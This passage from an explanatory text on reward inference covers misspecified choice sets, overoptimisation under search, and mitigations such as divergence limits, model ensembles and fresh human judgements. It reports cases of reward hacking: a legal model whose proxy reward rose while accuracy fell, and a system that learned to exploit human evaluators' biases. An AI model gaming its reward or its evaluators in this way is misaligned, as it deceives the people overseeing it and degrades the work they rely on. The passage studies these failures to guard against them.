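Both theorems are about small errors, but a developer can also be wrong about the kind of mistake people make. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrational decision-maker and inferred their rewards from short records of behaviour. The inferred rewards were far less accurate when they wrongly assumed ordinary noisy rationality than when they modelled the irrationality correctly.

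In one example, a decision-maker who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the larger reward isn't much better. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality, as did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. These were simulations with a short list of possible rewards, but they suggest that developers should find out which biases people have before trying to measure them precisely.

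People may also choose from fewer options than the developer thinks. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The same mistake could occur with hospital records. Suppose a doctor gives a kidney to a patient who will gain five life years, because the only other compatible patient would gain three. The records omit the second patient but list three incompatible ones, who would have gained 10, 15 and 20 years. The table shows how probable the doctor's choice is under two possible weights per life year, with $\beta = 1$.

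| Life years of the patients assumed to be available | Weight +0.1 | Weight −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 (correct) | 55% | 45% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 10% | 46% |
| 3, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 9% | 29% |

The doctor's choice is slight evidence that the doctor values life years when it is compared with the correct list. With the list in the records, the doctor seems to have picked the worst patient available, and the same choice favours the opposite view by more than four to one.

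Freedman, Shah and Dragan simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds and measured how much true value the robot lost by acting on the wrong inference. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's assumed list of options left out some of the person's real ones and included a better one that the person didn't have. It was 0.23 when the list included that better option along with all of the real ones. The median loss was zero in both cases, so a few large losses account for most of the harm. Freedman and her colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This helps only a little in the hospital example, because adding the missing patient to the list still leaves odds of about three to one in favor of the wrong conclusion. A questionnaire that shows both patients has an advantage here, because the researchers know what the options were.

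### What a search for high scores finds

Suppose the inference went well and left only modest errors in the reward. A system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. The options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's score for each option is its true value plus an independent error with standard deviation 0.5. The correlation between scores and true values is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about .89, which most researchers would be pleased with.

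The best of 1,000 such true values averages 3.24. Scores vary 1.12 times as widely as true values, so the top score averages about 3.6. But on average only 80% of a score ($1/1.25$) reflects true value, so the top-scoring option is worth about 2.9 and the remaining 0.7 is error. The errors average zero over all the options, but the option with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is too high.

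The system still gets 89% of what it would get with a perfect model, and searching more options continues to help. With a million options, the top one would score about 5.4 and be worth about 4.3.

Now suppose the model is exactly right about ordinary options, but one option in 1,000 is unlike anything in the survey. The model scores that option at 5, although it is worth nothing. In a set of 1,000 with one such option, the correlation between scores and true values is .99, and the average squared error is 0.025, a tenth of what it was before. Yet the system will almost certainly choose the worthless option. The next table shows the average results as the system searches more options drawn at random from this population.

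| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | True value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The score keeps rising, while the true value rises and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimisation. As the search gets larger, it goes from rarely finding the bad option to nearly always finding it.

### Low error, high regret

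Regret is the difference between the true value of the best available option and the true value of the option the system chooses. With 1,000 options, the model with errors everywhere has a regret of about 0.3. The model with one bad error has a regret of about 3.2, although its average error is much lower. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, while optimisation concentrates on the regions where its errors are large and positive.

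More data may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces the problem to the order of training. The reward model first learns from people's comparisons of answers from an early version of a language model. Training then moves the language model towards answers unlike the ones people judged. If no parameter values make the reward model right for all answers, the best values depend on which answers it has to score.

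The linear model of dependents has this problem, since its best weight fell sharply once some patients had six dependents. A million more answers about small families would only make the estimate of the old weight more precise. Ackermann and colleagues show that, because of this problem, standard training may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data and training.

This has happened to real systems in recent experiments. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 held-out cases. The proxy reward rose during training, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and only four changed the other way. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work as they got worse. *Real-Time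 Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A reward model fitted to moral judgements could easily learn to do the same, since people who apologise do often deserve more credit.

Overall performance can also improve while one type of failure gets worse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained on rewards from a vision model completed more tasks but made a specific type of error more often. A developer who monitored only the success rate would have missed this. The Moral Machine model that sacrificed jaywalkers to save animals had a similar fault, which average accuracy also hid.

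### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest safeguard is to stop optimising early. In the search example, a system that examined 100 options would do better than one that examined 1,000. Developers usually apply a less strict limit, subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour diverges from where it started.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much divergence a given amount of data can justify. They model training as a choice among options with normally distributed values, guided by pairwise comparisons, much as in the example above. The gain in true reward over the starting system, $\Delta$, then obeys

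$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is 8.7, so permitting more divergence than that cannot raise the limit on the gain and only gives the system more room to exploit errors. Where data are the constraint, each additional comparison raises the limit by less than the one before, and doubling the limit would require increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to about 8 trillion.

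The researchers tested the formula by using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and training much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. The highest true reward each small model could achieve, as scored by the large model, rose with the amount of data almost exactly as predicted. For the smallest models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The researchers found each peak in true reward by checking the large model's scores. A developer training on human values has no such scores and would need fresh human judgements to know when to stop.

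A limit on divergence may also fail to prevent the problem. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a set of 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. If that figure is an average per word or word fragment, as is common, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. A limit tight enough to prevent the drop might also have prevented most useful learning. *PIRA* (2025) similarly says that such constraints often leave part of a model's potential unused.

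Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that very capable systems will need limits. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, including rewards inferred from a model of human choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward will do worse than an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's values. Preventing this through a better reward would require an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, and sixty answers to two-option questions supply at most 60 bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avert such a catastrophe and still produce something valuable. The argument is most convincing for agents that can bring about an enormous range of outcomes, and less so for a program that only ranks patients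 on a waiting list, which has far fewer ways to go wrong.

### Keeping several models

Developers can also keep several models that fit the data equally well and let the system act only where they agree. If the models' errors are independent, even averaging the models helps. In the search example, averaging four models instead of using one reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the chosen option's value from 2.9 to 3.1.

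Averaging several models doesn't remove the errors they share. Five linear models, each fitted to a different sample of the same answers, would all give too many points to a patient with six dependents, so their agreement would not be evidence that the score was right. The models therefore need to differ in form. For example, the linear model and the threshold model favoured different patients when one had six dependents and the other had more life years to gain, so a system with both could use the disagreement as a signal to ask a person. This is consistent with the evidence from language models, where *PIRA* describes groups of reward models as giving "partial robustness" against overoptimisation.

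A second reward model, kept out of training, can also help detect overoptimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes measuring overoptimisation by the gap between this model's scores and those of the reward model used in training. If the training model's scores keep rising and the second model's don't, the system is probably exploiting a flaw in the training model. The gap won't reveal a flaw that both models share.

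Sometimes a system has to act when its models disagree and nobody is available to ask. It could choose the option with the best worst case, but that can be very cautious. Suppose one model scores option A at 5 and the other scores it at 1, while both score option B at 2. The worst-case rule picks B. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops an alternative based on regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. The regret from choosing A is at most 1, whereas the regret from choosing B could be 3, so a rule that minimises the worst regret picks A. Both rules depend on having at least one model that is roughly right.

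### Asking people about what the system does

The most informative new data are judgements of what the trained system does. In the search example, a person looking at the chosen option would see at once that it was worthless, but thousands more judgements of ordinary options would not reveal this. Developers can add judgements of the system's behaviour to the data, refit the reward model and train again. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeating this cycle slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

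When new judgements are too expensive to collect, Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. If the trained system has become three times as likely to give one of the two answers in a comparison, and twice as likely to give the other, that comparison counts six times as much. They report better results than standard methods on summarising text and chatbot replies. But reweighting can't supply judgements of answers nobody has seen, and the estimates become unstable when a few comparisons have most of the weight.

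Developers should also check whether the reward works for systems other than the one they developed it with. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards could fail when reused to train new systems from scratch. The original system's good behaviour may have depended on the path its training took, which a new system might not follow.

Fresh judgements help only if people can recognise a bad result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised a system's performance as rated by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its true score fell by 1.8. The system had learned to exploit the evaluators' biases. Wen and colleagues could detect this because they had a trusted score to compare with the ratings. Moral questions have no answer key, so a system that had become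 better at defending bad decisions could appear to be making better decisions. One precaution is to ask some raters to judge the decision without seeing the system's justification, and to investigate cases where seeing the justification changes the verdict.
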